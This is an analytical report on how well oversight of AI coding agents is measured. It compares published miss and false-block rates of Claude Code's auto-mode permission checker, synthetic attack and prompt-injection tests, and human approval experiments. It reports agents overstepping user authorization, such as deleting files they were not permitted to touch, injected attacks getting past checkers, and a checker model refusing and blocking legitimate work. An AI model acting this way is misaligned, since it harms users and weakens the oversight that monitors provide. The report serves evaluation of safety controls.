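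Agents in real use also stop for different reasons from agents in most tests. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. In the tests by Sarkar and by Bandara and colleagues, an escalation usually means the agent has reached the limit of its authority. A choice between two reasonable designs is harder to include in a synthetic workload, because the tester would have to decide in advance whether a good agent should ask.

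*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on these figures, using almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had installed a logging tool. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while the agent asked for clarification in 3.0–3.2%. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

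Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising. Their users are open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, while Anthropic sampled interactive use in general. The two teams also studied different months. Either difference could have affected the results. A developer who wants a synthetic workload to match the rate at which Claude Code asks questions would have to choose between two logs of the same product, which differ even on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often.

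Most objections in SWE-chat came after the agent had finished a turn. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts. An escalation rate leaves out these objections, as does any test that ends when the agent gives its first answer.

### Test traffic in the logs

In Anthropic's API sample, the cluster with the highest average risk (6.0 out of 10) consisted of calls that built backdoors to leak API keys, the passwords that programs use. Anthropic suspects that many of its riskiest clusters are security evaluations, but it can't be sure because customers' tests and real work arrive through the same API. It also can't tell whether anyone executed the financial trades that Claude ordered.

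In March 2026 OpenAI published figures on its own staff's coding agents, where it is better placed to know which runs were tests. It had used a model to monitor tens of millions of trajectories, each the full record of one agent run, and about 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million, the rate is between one in 20,000 and one in 90,000. Many of those alerts came from red-team exercises, in which people tried to provoke bad behavior. If half did, the rate in ordinary work would be between one in 40,000 and one in 180,000.

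These are rates of alerts, so they exclude anything the monitor missed and include any false alarms. They also exclude unmonitored runs, which OpenAI put at less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local setups. But 0.1% is 20 to 90 times the share of runs that raised an alert. If 0.1% of runs went unmonitored and one in 20 of them deserved an alert, the true total would be at least double the reported one.

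Test traffic can overwhelm a low base rate. Write s for the share of logged actions that come from tests, d for the share of test actions that are dangerous and b for the base rate in genuine use. Then

logged rate = s × d + (1 − s) × b

Suppose that tests make up 0.5% of the logged actions, that half of the test actions are dangerous, and that one in 10,000 genuine actions is too. Dangerous actions would then make up 0.26% of the log, which is 26 times the genuine rate. If a developer built a workload with the logged rate, about 19% of the flags from the hypothetical checker in the first section would be right, compared with less than 1% in genuine use.

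The contamination affects the kinds of danger in a log as well as the amount. If most of the dangerous actions come from other people's evaluations, a workload modeled on that log copies scenarios that testers had already invented. Deleting everything that looks like a test could also remove real attacks. Anthropic's privacy safeguards also drop clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous action taken by only two customers' agents would not appear in the published results.

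### Which kinds of work

Estimates of how much agent work is software work depend on what researchers count. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software, so its data are not limited to one model provider. Software-related tools make up 67% of these tools and 90% of their use, but the use figure is based on downloads, and a downloaded tool may never be called.

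*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and found a wider spread of fields. It analyzed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among those whose builders named a field, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services, with some systems serving more than one. The survey counts each system once, whether it has hundreds of daily users or a million, so its percentages can't be used to estimate each field's share of agent actions.

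In the same survey, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. An ordinary turn in Claude Code is thus about as long as the longest runs in most of the surveyed systems. A synthetic workload of 50-step tasks would test parts of an oversight scheme that many deployed agents rarely reach, while a workload of five-step tasks would miss coding agents' long runs.

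Pan and colleagues found their respondents through a summit, a meetup, an online course and professional networks between July and October 2025. They advise against treating the results as fixed prevalence estimates. That seems right for the 68% in particular, since builders had limited agents' autonomy to keep them reliable, and agents have become much more capable since then.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks with human work in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They used a language model to match a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks to US occupations. Most of the benchmark effort went into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance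 largely to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to specify and their results easy to check.

Employment is a poor guide to how often today's agents will interrupt someone, though. Agents also do a disproportionate amount of software work in real use, so benchmarks dominated by programming may be closer to current agent traffic than to the economy. Neither average is much help to a law firm deciding whether to deploy an agent. The firm needs the scheme's rates on legal work, and the benchmarks contain very little legal work from which to estimate them.

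Even within programming, benchmarks differ from real use. In a benchmark, the agent typically gets complete instructions and has to produce a working change to the code. According to *SWE-chat*, the most common specific request from real users was to explain existing code (18.2% of prompts), ahead of creating new code (12.1%). *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task up front and refined their requests as they went. As requests change, an action that was outside the user's instructions can fall within them ten minutes later. Tests that use only complete instructions don't show whether an oversight scheme can track such changes.

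### Changes within a year

The composition of real use has shifted quickly enough to make a workload out of date within months:

| Share | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code | 33% (October 2025) | 19% (April 2026) | Anthropic |
| Claude Code sessions spent deploying, configuring or running software | 14% (October 2025) | 21% (April 2026) | Anthropic |
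| Claude Code sessions spent on writing or data analysis | About 10% (October 2025) | About 20% (April 2026) | Anthropic |
| Logged sessions in which an agent wrote over 99% of the committed code | Under 20% (February 2026) | Over 50% (recent months, as of September 2026) | Baumann and colleagues |
| Tool use involving tools that change things, rather than only read or reason | 27% (November 2024) | 65% (February 2026) | *How are AI agents used?* |

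Several of these changes probably raise the stakes of an average action. Deploying software can affect customers at once, whereas a programmer can usually test a bug fix before anyone else sees it. A scheme that escalates a larger share of deployments than of bug fixes would have interrupted people more often in April 2026 than in October 2025 under the same rules.

Results can also change as more sessions are added. An earlier analysis of 6,000 SWE-chat sessions found that 44% of agent-written code survived into the developers' final commits. With almost 18,000 sessions, the figure is 59%. Better models may explain some of the increase, but the larger sample also includes different developers and projects.

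Companies also change how oversight works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 14, new sessions on several plans would send actions to an automated checker instead of asking the user to approve them. Users had been approving 97% of the permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions already started in a mode that bypasses them. The February figures on auto-approval therefore describe how users switched away from manual approval when it was the default, which it no longer is for many of them. A simulation of late 2026 that based its users' behavior on those figures would model an older version of the product.

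The amount of agent work per person has grown too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the company's employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an unusually heavy user of its own models, so these numbers can't be generalized to the average company. But with this much output, "a person in the loop" implies less oversight than it did when one person watched one agent, and a simulation of work at Anthropic would be unrealistic if its reviewer read every output.

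Like the other interactive records, Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions leaves out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. This gap matters for oversight because there may be nobody present in such runs to answer an escalation.

Public datasets also have gaps. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of agent sessions from the code-hosting site GitHub, notes that one earlier dataset was released without the prompts, tool inputs and agent output. It also argues that SWE-chat overrepresents successful sessions, because developers must install the logging tool and commit its records along with their code. Nearly all sessions in *AgentLogs* come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

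Baumann and colleagues calculate how far unlogged failures could lower their average success score. A model rated the success of their logged sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If unlogged, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the true total and scored zero, the average would be 58.6. In some abandoned sessions, the user may have stopped the agent because it was doing something alarming, and a log tied to committed code is likely to miss these sessions.

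## A coding agent's permission checker measured on several workloads

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic and outside researchers have measured this checker on real traffic and several synthetic workloads, and the published miss rates range from 5.7% to 81.0%.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), fixed rules first allow many actions that the company considers low-risk, such as reading a file, and the checker judges the rest. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. It compares each action with more than twenty rules against actions such as irreversible deletion, sending data to outsiders and weakening security settings. It also judges whether the user authorized the action, and under its instructions, anything the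 agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, then a slower second stage reasons about them and makes the final decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. Claude Code stops and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic published its first error rates in that report, in March 2026. In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In August, Anthropic reported a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of auto mode on the tasks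 from *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

| Workload | Date and source | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real calls from Anthropic's employees | March, Anthropic | Not measured | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Real overreaching actions | March, Anthropic | 17% of 52 | Not measured |
| Synthetic data-theft attempts | March, Anthropic | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions that change something | April, Ji and colleagues | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
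| Ambiguous tasks, only the actions the checker judged | April, Ji and colleagues | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| The same ambiguous tasks, newer version | November, Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Banking and workplace-chat tasks | November, Yang and colleagues | Not measured | About 12% of 224 |
| Synthetic attacks placed in real coding sessions | August, Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic | 12%, then 7% after changes | Not reported |
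| Dangerous commands from the tester experiment | August, Anthropic | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |

The rows differ in more than their workloads. The product changed between March and November, the testers had different ways of deciding which actions were dangerous, and they did not all count the same actions.

### Anthropic's first three samples

Anthropic ran the same checker on all three samples in March, so a change of version can't explain the differences between the results. The 52 overreaching actions come from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The agent was trying to help but went further than the user had allowed, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The checker missed nine of the 52 actions, or 17%, and the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%.

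For the 1,000 generated data-theft attempts, the interval is 4.4% to 7.3% if the attempts are independent. It doesn't overlap with the other interval, so the gap between 17% and 5.7% is probably due to the kind of danger, not chance. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A vague request is much easier to mistake for permission to delete something than for permission to send confidential data to a stranger.

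The true miss rate may also be higher than 17%. The sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and Anthropic used its test set of overreaching actions to tune the first stage and compare checker designs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* later reported the result as catching "roughly 83% of overeager behaviors", without mentioning in that passage that it came from 52 cases.

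Anthropic has not published a base rate for dangerous actions. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, then out of a million actions the checker would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 4,000 acceptable ones, so about 2% of its blocks would be correct. On an even mix of dangerous and acceptable actions, over 99% would be correct. At the one-in-10,000 rate, the share of correct blocks would stay between 1.7% and 2.2% across the whole interval for the miss rate, but the number of dangerous actions that run could be anywhere from 9 to 30 per million actions.

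The mix of actions also affects whether the checker's second stage seems worthwhile. The first stage alone blocks 8.5% of acceptable actions and misses 6.6% of the 52 overreaching ones. (That is 3.4 actions, so the figure is probably an average over several runs.) If one action in 10,000 is overreaching, adding the second stage prevents about 81,000 false blocks per million actions and lets through about ten more overreaching actions. But on an even mix, the first stage alone gets about 7.6% of actions wrong, while both stages together get 8.7% wrong. A developer who tested only on an even mix and counted both kinds of error equally might have removed the second stage, leaving users with about 21 times as many false blocks.

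### Ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance work: deleting old branches of a codebase, canceling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The user's aim is clear, but many requests don't specify which items they cover. For each of the four kinds of work, the requests vary in how explicit the instruction is (four levels), how broadly it describes the items (four levels) and whether mistakes would have a low or high impact (two levels). The test environment contains items the user has authorized the agent to change and similar items the user hasn't authorized it to change.

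The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected unauthorized items. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 run, a miss rate of 81.0%. The product does not send some of the counted actions to the checker. Among the 160 that the checker did judge, it missed 64 of 91 unauthorized actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorized ones (31.9%).

The same 22 false blocks are 19.8% of all authorized actions and 31.9% of the authorized actions the checker judged. Counting only judged actions therefore makes auto mode look better on misses and worse on false blocks, although its behavior is the same. The 81.0% miss rate is more relevant to a user who wants to know what the whole product would stop on these tasks, and the 70.3% miss rate is more relevant to a developer who wants to improve the checker.

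The checker blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions it judged and 32% of the authorized ones, so a block was almost no evidence of whether the user had authorized the action. Only 55% of its blocks were right, even though 57% of the actions it judged were unauthorized. For the same mix of actions, the error rates Anthropic had published a month earlier would have predicted that over 99% of blocks were right. That forecast would have been badly wrong because the checker's error rates on these tasks were so different.

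Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the workload. In Anthropic's cases the agent had overstepped by accident in ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized items close together in their benchmark. They warn against treating their results as rates for real traffic. Their explanation fits Anthropic's finding that most misses involved a wrong judgment about the user's consent.

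Anthropic's false-block rate also limits how common such ambiguity can have been among the acceptable actions in its sample. Its 10,000 calls included 40 false blocks, and a false-block rate of 31.9% would produce that many from about 125 acceptable actions. If the checker behaves the same way in ordinary work, acceptable actions as ambiguous as these made up at most a little more than 1% of the calls. This limit doesn't apply to dangerous actions, and ambiguous ones could make up a much larger share of those.

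The error rates also depend on the benchmark's mix of requests. File deletions account for 84 of the 142 unauthorized actions, and the checker missed 93% of those, compared with 53% of unauthorized job cancellations. Giving the four kinds of work equal weight would lower the overall miss rate from 81% to 75%, although the rate for restarting services is based on only four unauthorized actions. The miss rate was 88.1% for low-impact requests and 74.7% for high-impact ones, but the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. A company whose agents mostly work on live systems could therefore see more false blocks than one whose agents mostly work on test systems, even with the same checker.

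Some of the labels could also be wrong. Ji and colleagues had Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, compare each action with a list of authorized items. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%, but a person who disagreed at the same rate across all 253 actions would dispute about 30 labels. Even if all 30 were authorized actions that Claude Opus had wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%. Labeling mistakes of this kind can't explain the gap with Anthropic's result.

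A separate comparison of whole tasks found only a small benefit from auto mode. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely (32.8%) with auto mode and 38 (29.7%) without any permission checks. Ji and colleagues ran each request once in each mode, so a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

### The same tasks in November

Yang and colleagues ran the 128 requests on Claude Code and on two other coding agents with similar checkers, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions (54%) and blocked 37% of authorized ones. Codex's checker missed 78 of 84 unauthorized actions (93%) and blocked 10% of authorized ones, and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%) and blocked 31%.

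These figures don't rank the checkers fairly, because each one judged the actions of its own agent. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 unauthorized actions, far fewer than Codex's agent did on the same requests, and those 24 may have been easier or harder to recognize than Codex's. The sample is also too small for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 24 runs from about a third to almost three-quarters.

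The checker's decisions also varied from run to run. Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's checker, which missed 10 of them in one repeat and 16 in another. Across runs, the miss rate was 42%, 54% or 67%, although the actions, labels and product version were the same.

The fall from 70.3% in April to 54% in November therefore doesn't show that the checker improved. The difference is small enough to be chance, and other things changed too. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April and Sonnet 5.5 in November, and the November checker used Sonnet 5. Yang and colleagues also labeled actions with a program that compared them with the list of authorized items, instead of asking a model. Because the newer agent responded differently to the same requests, the checker faced a different workload, in which 32% of the actions were unauthorized, compared with 57% in April.

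The November results do cover a more current product. Yang and colleagues tested version 2.1.311. Auto mode has been the default starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Across the three products, 132 of the 143 actions labeled unauthorized broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, so deleting a colleague's counts as unauthorized.

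Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the missing rules and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its false-block rate fell from 42% to 2%. The other two checkers also missed far fewer actions. Since the actions and labels stayed the same, the improvement must come mainly from the added rules, although some could be variation between runs.

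This also suggests why the checker blocked authorized and unauthorized actions at similar rates. If a request covers the user's files and a colleague's files equally well, a checker that relies on the request has no good way to separate them. Making the checker stricter prevents more mistakes but blocks more legitimate work, and making it more lenient does the reverse. The checker's instructions treat whatever the user hasn't authorized as forbidden, which is an argument for blocking actions on the colleague's files, but applying that standard consistently would also block many actions that the answer key allows.

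The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken instructions, which real users would probably write more often. They also reran all the tasks with the added sentences, and the agents proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. That is good news for users who give clear instructions, but it means a miss rate could not be calculated from these runs.

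A checker can miss fewer unauthorized actions without getting better at recognizing them, so a miss rate needs to be reported with a false-block rate. In a further test, Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, and misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the stronger model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

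Those 224 actions come from banking and workplace-chat tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that encounter malicious instructions in what they read. With its normal model, Claude Code's checker falsely blocked about 12% of them, compared with 37% of the authorized actions in the maintenance tasks. The product version and labeling principle were the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that the workload affects the false-block rate. Both rates are far above the 0.4% in Anthropic's internal traffic, but that figure also comes from an older version and a different way of identifying acceptable actions.

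### Synthetic attacks

Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work for two weeks. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which changed the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then retested the checker, adding attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

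Here the attacks stayed the same and the product changed, so the product changes caused the improvement. Part of it could come from changes that help only with the attacks Anthropic had seen. On unseen attacks, the checker caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its original miss rate on the unseen attacks was also 12%, the new rate would be about 8%, which suggests that most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks or the false-block rate before and after the change, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval or tell whether the checker simply became stricter.

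Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the checker's weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The miss rate in ordinary use could still be higher than 7%, because an agent that is trying to help can be harder to judge than an obviously malicious one. The March checker missed 17% of real overreaching actions but only 5.7% of synthetic data-theft attempts.

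Trajectory Labs, another outside evaluator, tested whether malicious instructions in material the agent reads could make it do something harmful. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.42% if all 720 attempts are independent, but 4.1% if every run of a scenario has the same outcome, which leaves only 72 independent trials. The appropriate limit lies between the two and depends on how much outcomes vary between runs of the same scenario.

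The results for Codex do not resolve this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex's automatic review mode, had a success rate of 5.83% (42 of 720 attempts). Those successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. Publishing the number of successes in each scenario would show how similar the repeats were, at least for that product.

Neither limit applies to the checker's miss rate, because the denominator is attempts to mislead the agent. If the agent ignores the malicious instructions, it never proposes the dangerous action, and the checker has nothing to catch. With the permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Auto mode could therefore have prevented very few attacks in this test, however good its checker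 was. Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying models.

The results also depend on the age of the attacks and products. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. A real attacker could optimize against the current model. The test used Claude Code 2.1.205 and a July version of Codex, and OpenAI had released a new version of its review mode by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

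### Blocks per session

At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, 33% of sessions with 100 independent actions would contain at least one false block. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports a much lower figure from Gusto, a software company that uses Claude Code. In its own analysis, the team found a denial in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May. That figure includes correct denials, so at most about 10% of the transcripts contained a false one.

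Session length alone could account for the difference. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session with about 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of a false block. One Gusto engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed works in bursts of about twenty minutes. False blocks could also be concentrated in a few sessions, and Gusto's transcripts may include sessions that never used auto mode. All of these explanations are possible even if the checker is no more accurate at Gusto than at Anthropic.

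The estimated share of sessions with a false block also depends on which actions Anthropic counted, which its report doesn't specify. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026), a collection of 4,000 real agent actions from the SWE-chat sessions, gives a rough idea of how many actions reach a checker. Under auto mode's rules, 2,110 of them would. If Anthropic's 0.4% applies only to checked actions, a session of 100 actions would have about 53 chances of a false block, and 19% of such sessions would contain at least one. If the 10,000 calls also included unchecked actions in the same proportion, the rate among checked actions would be about 0.8%, and the original 33% would stand. The documentation for *SWE-BENIGN* warns against using its own block rates as estimates for deployed traffic, partly because its data come from a few dozen heavy users.

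Anthropic presents the Gusto figure as evidence that auto mode does "real work without slowing legitimate tasks". A count of denials can't support that conclusion, because at a base rate of one in 10,000, almost all denials would be false positives.

A false block often does little harm because the agent usually finds another way to continue. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 checked actions on average to reach the 20 blocks that bring in the user. Three blocks in a row are more likely than they would be if blocks were independent, because an agent may try a similar action after a block.

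*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a checker in another coding tool, Cursor, that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. About 7% of chats have at least one interruption. If every block interrupted the user and blocks were independent, a chat with two reviewed actions would have about an 8% chance of an interruption. The figure for chats can be this low because the checker reviews only a small share of actions and the agent can usually continue after a block without asking the user.

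Cursor's 4% includes correct blocks, while Claude Code's 0.4% counts only false ones, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The test workloads also differ. Gomes and McPeak started with about 12 hours of their company's own sessions and removed repeats of common actions, which left 6,122 labeled examples. They added synthetic cases because the worst actions were too rare in normal use. Removing repeats avoids labeling the same routine command hundreds of times, but it also gives routine commands less weight than they have in normal use.

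### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions under auto mode and manual approval. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 represents damage like deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

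These are real sessions with real consequences, which no synthetic workload can provide. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for more dangerous work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. If many users do this, sessions with manual approval would contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally good at preventing it. People may also use auto mode for long unattended runs, which give an agent more opportunities to cause harm and could bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

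The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of sessions with manual approval and 3% of sessions in auto mode. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode or the number of sessions behind either percentage. Randomly assigning users to a mode and counting harm across all their sessions would remove the bias from users choosing their own mode, but serious harm may be so rare that the experiment would need very many sessions.

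## Tests that plant a dangerous item in front of a person

Escalating an action to a person prevents harm only if that person notices the danger. The invented scheme in the first section sends 25% of dangerous actions to a reviewer. If the reviewer refuses only 13.6% of those, the review stops 3.4% of all dangerous actions instead of the intended 25%.

In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, people refused a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. This was a planted test, in which a tester places a dangerous-looking item among ordinary ones to see whether a reviewer catches it. The tester knows which item is dangerous and can show one to every reviewer, so the result doesn't depend on who chose manual approval, unlike Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions.

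### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior.

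They refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that the checker allowed. The remaining two numbers follow from the totals:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
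| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. The commands that got past the checker were apparently harder for people to catch too. Adding the testers behind the checker would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, the expected total would have been about 953.

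Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe prompts or the checker blocked them in this study, so the comparison covers only how often each missed dangerous ones. The checker's low false-block rate on Anthropic's internal traffic suggests it didn't reach 89% by blocking almost everything.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's block rate stayed flat. The overall 13.6% is therefore another weighted average, this time of early and late commands. If those two rates covered every dangerous command, about 28% of the commands came late. If half had come late, the same testers would have refused 11%.

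Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, but there are others. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Testers may also have learned from 50 harmless prompts to expect safe requests. A break would help with fatigue but wouldn't necessarily change that expectation.

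### Biases in the design

Some features of the experiment probably made people look less careful than they would be at work, which would make the 13.6% too low as an estimate for working developers. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a vendor's test environment could do real harm. They also didn't know the project as well as its own developers would, which makes it harder to notice that a command affects the wrong folder or server.

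A personal stake might help less than one would hope. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people in laboratory search tasks detected rare targets better when some targets earned larger rewards than others. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

Other features of the test would make the 13.6% too high. The command was clearly dangerous, and because it replaced an ordinary prompt, it probably had little to do with the agent's task. A harmful command in real work may look like a sensible next step. Every session also contained a dangerous prompt, and most developers probably see them far less often.

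The effect of telling the testers about the evaluation is harder to predict. People who know they are being watched usually try harder, which would raise the refusal rate. But these testers were in a coding study, so they may have put the extra effort into the code and treated the prompts as an interruption.

No calculation can combine these biases into a corrected rate for real use. The experiment is strong evidence that most people can miss a blatant danger under these conditions. The checker also did far better than the testers on these commands, and developers would have to catch six and a half times the share that the testers caught to match it. The experiment is much weaker evidence about subtle dangers, on which the checker did far worse.

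### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. Anthropic had put the rate at 93% in March.

Careful people who rarely see anything dangerous would also have a high approval rate, because nearly all their prompts are safe. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A careful user refuses every dangerous prompt and also refuses 2.9% of safe ones, for example because the agent has misunderstood the task. A careless user approves 86.4% of dangerous prompts, as the testers did, and refuses 3% of safe ones. Both approve 97.0% of prompts overall. Similarly, the rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less attentive or that the agent proposed fewer actions worth refusing.

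Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. This shows that users don't approve everything they see. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, such as the design, the order of the work or the choice of tools, so a user could read plans and permission requests equally carefully and still reject far more plans.

Users also change which prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command in practice. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. The 97% covers only the prompts that remain, so it doesn't measure how much people oversee the agent.

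Surveys give more direct evidence about attention, although they rely on self-reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action. Of these developers, 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so people seem to look harder at some dangers than at others.

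Developers who review code carefully are not clearly more careful about approving an agent's actions. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Researchers who recruit security-conscious developers for an oversight test therefore can't assume that they will read prompts more carefully.

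Approving quickly can also be reasonable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Participants' decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where it was running. Someone may sensibly approve a deletion in a disposable test environment after a glance, but study the same command for a minute on a live system. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a stable preference.

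Sometimes a prompt doesn't contain the information a user needs to refuse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine even if the script is dangerous. The reports can't provide a miss rate, because they leave out every case in which a user refused in time. But they do show that a test with a clearly dangerous command is incomplete, because it measures whether people read the prompt, not whether the prompt tells them enough to recognize the danger.

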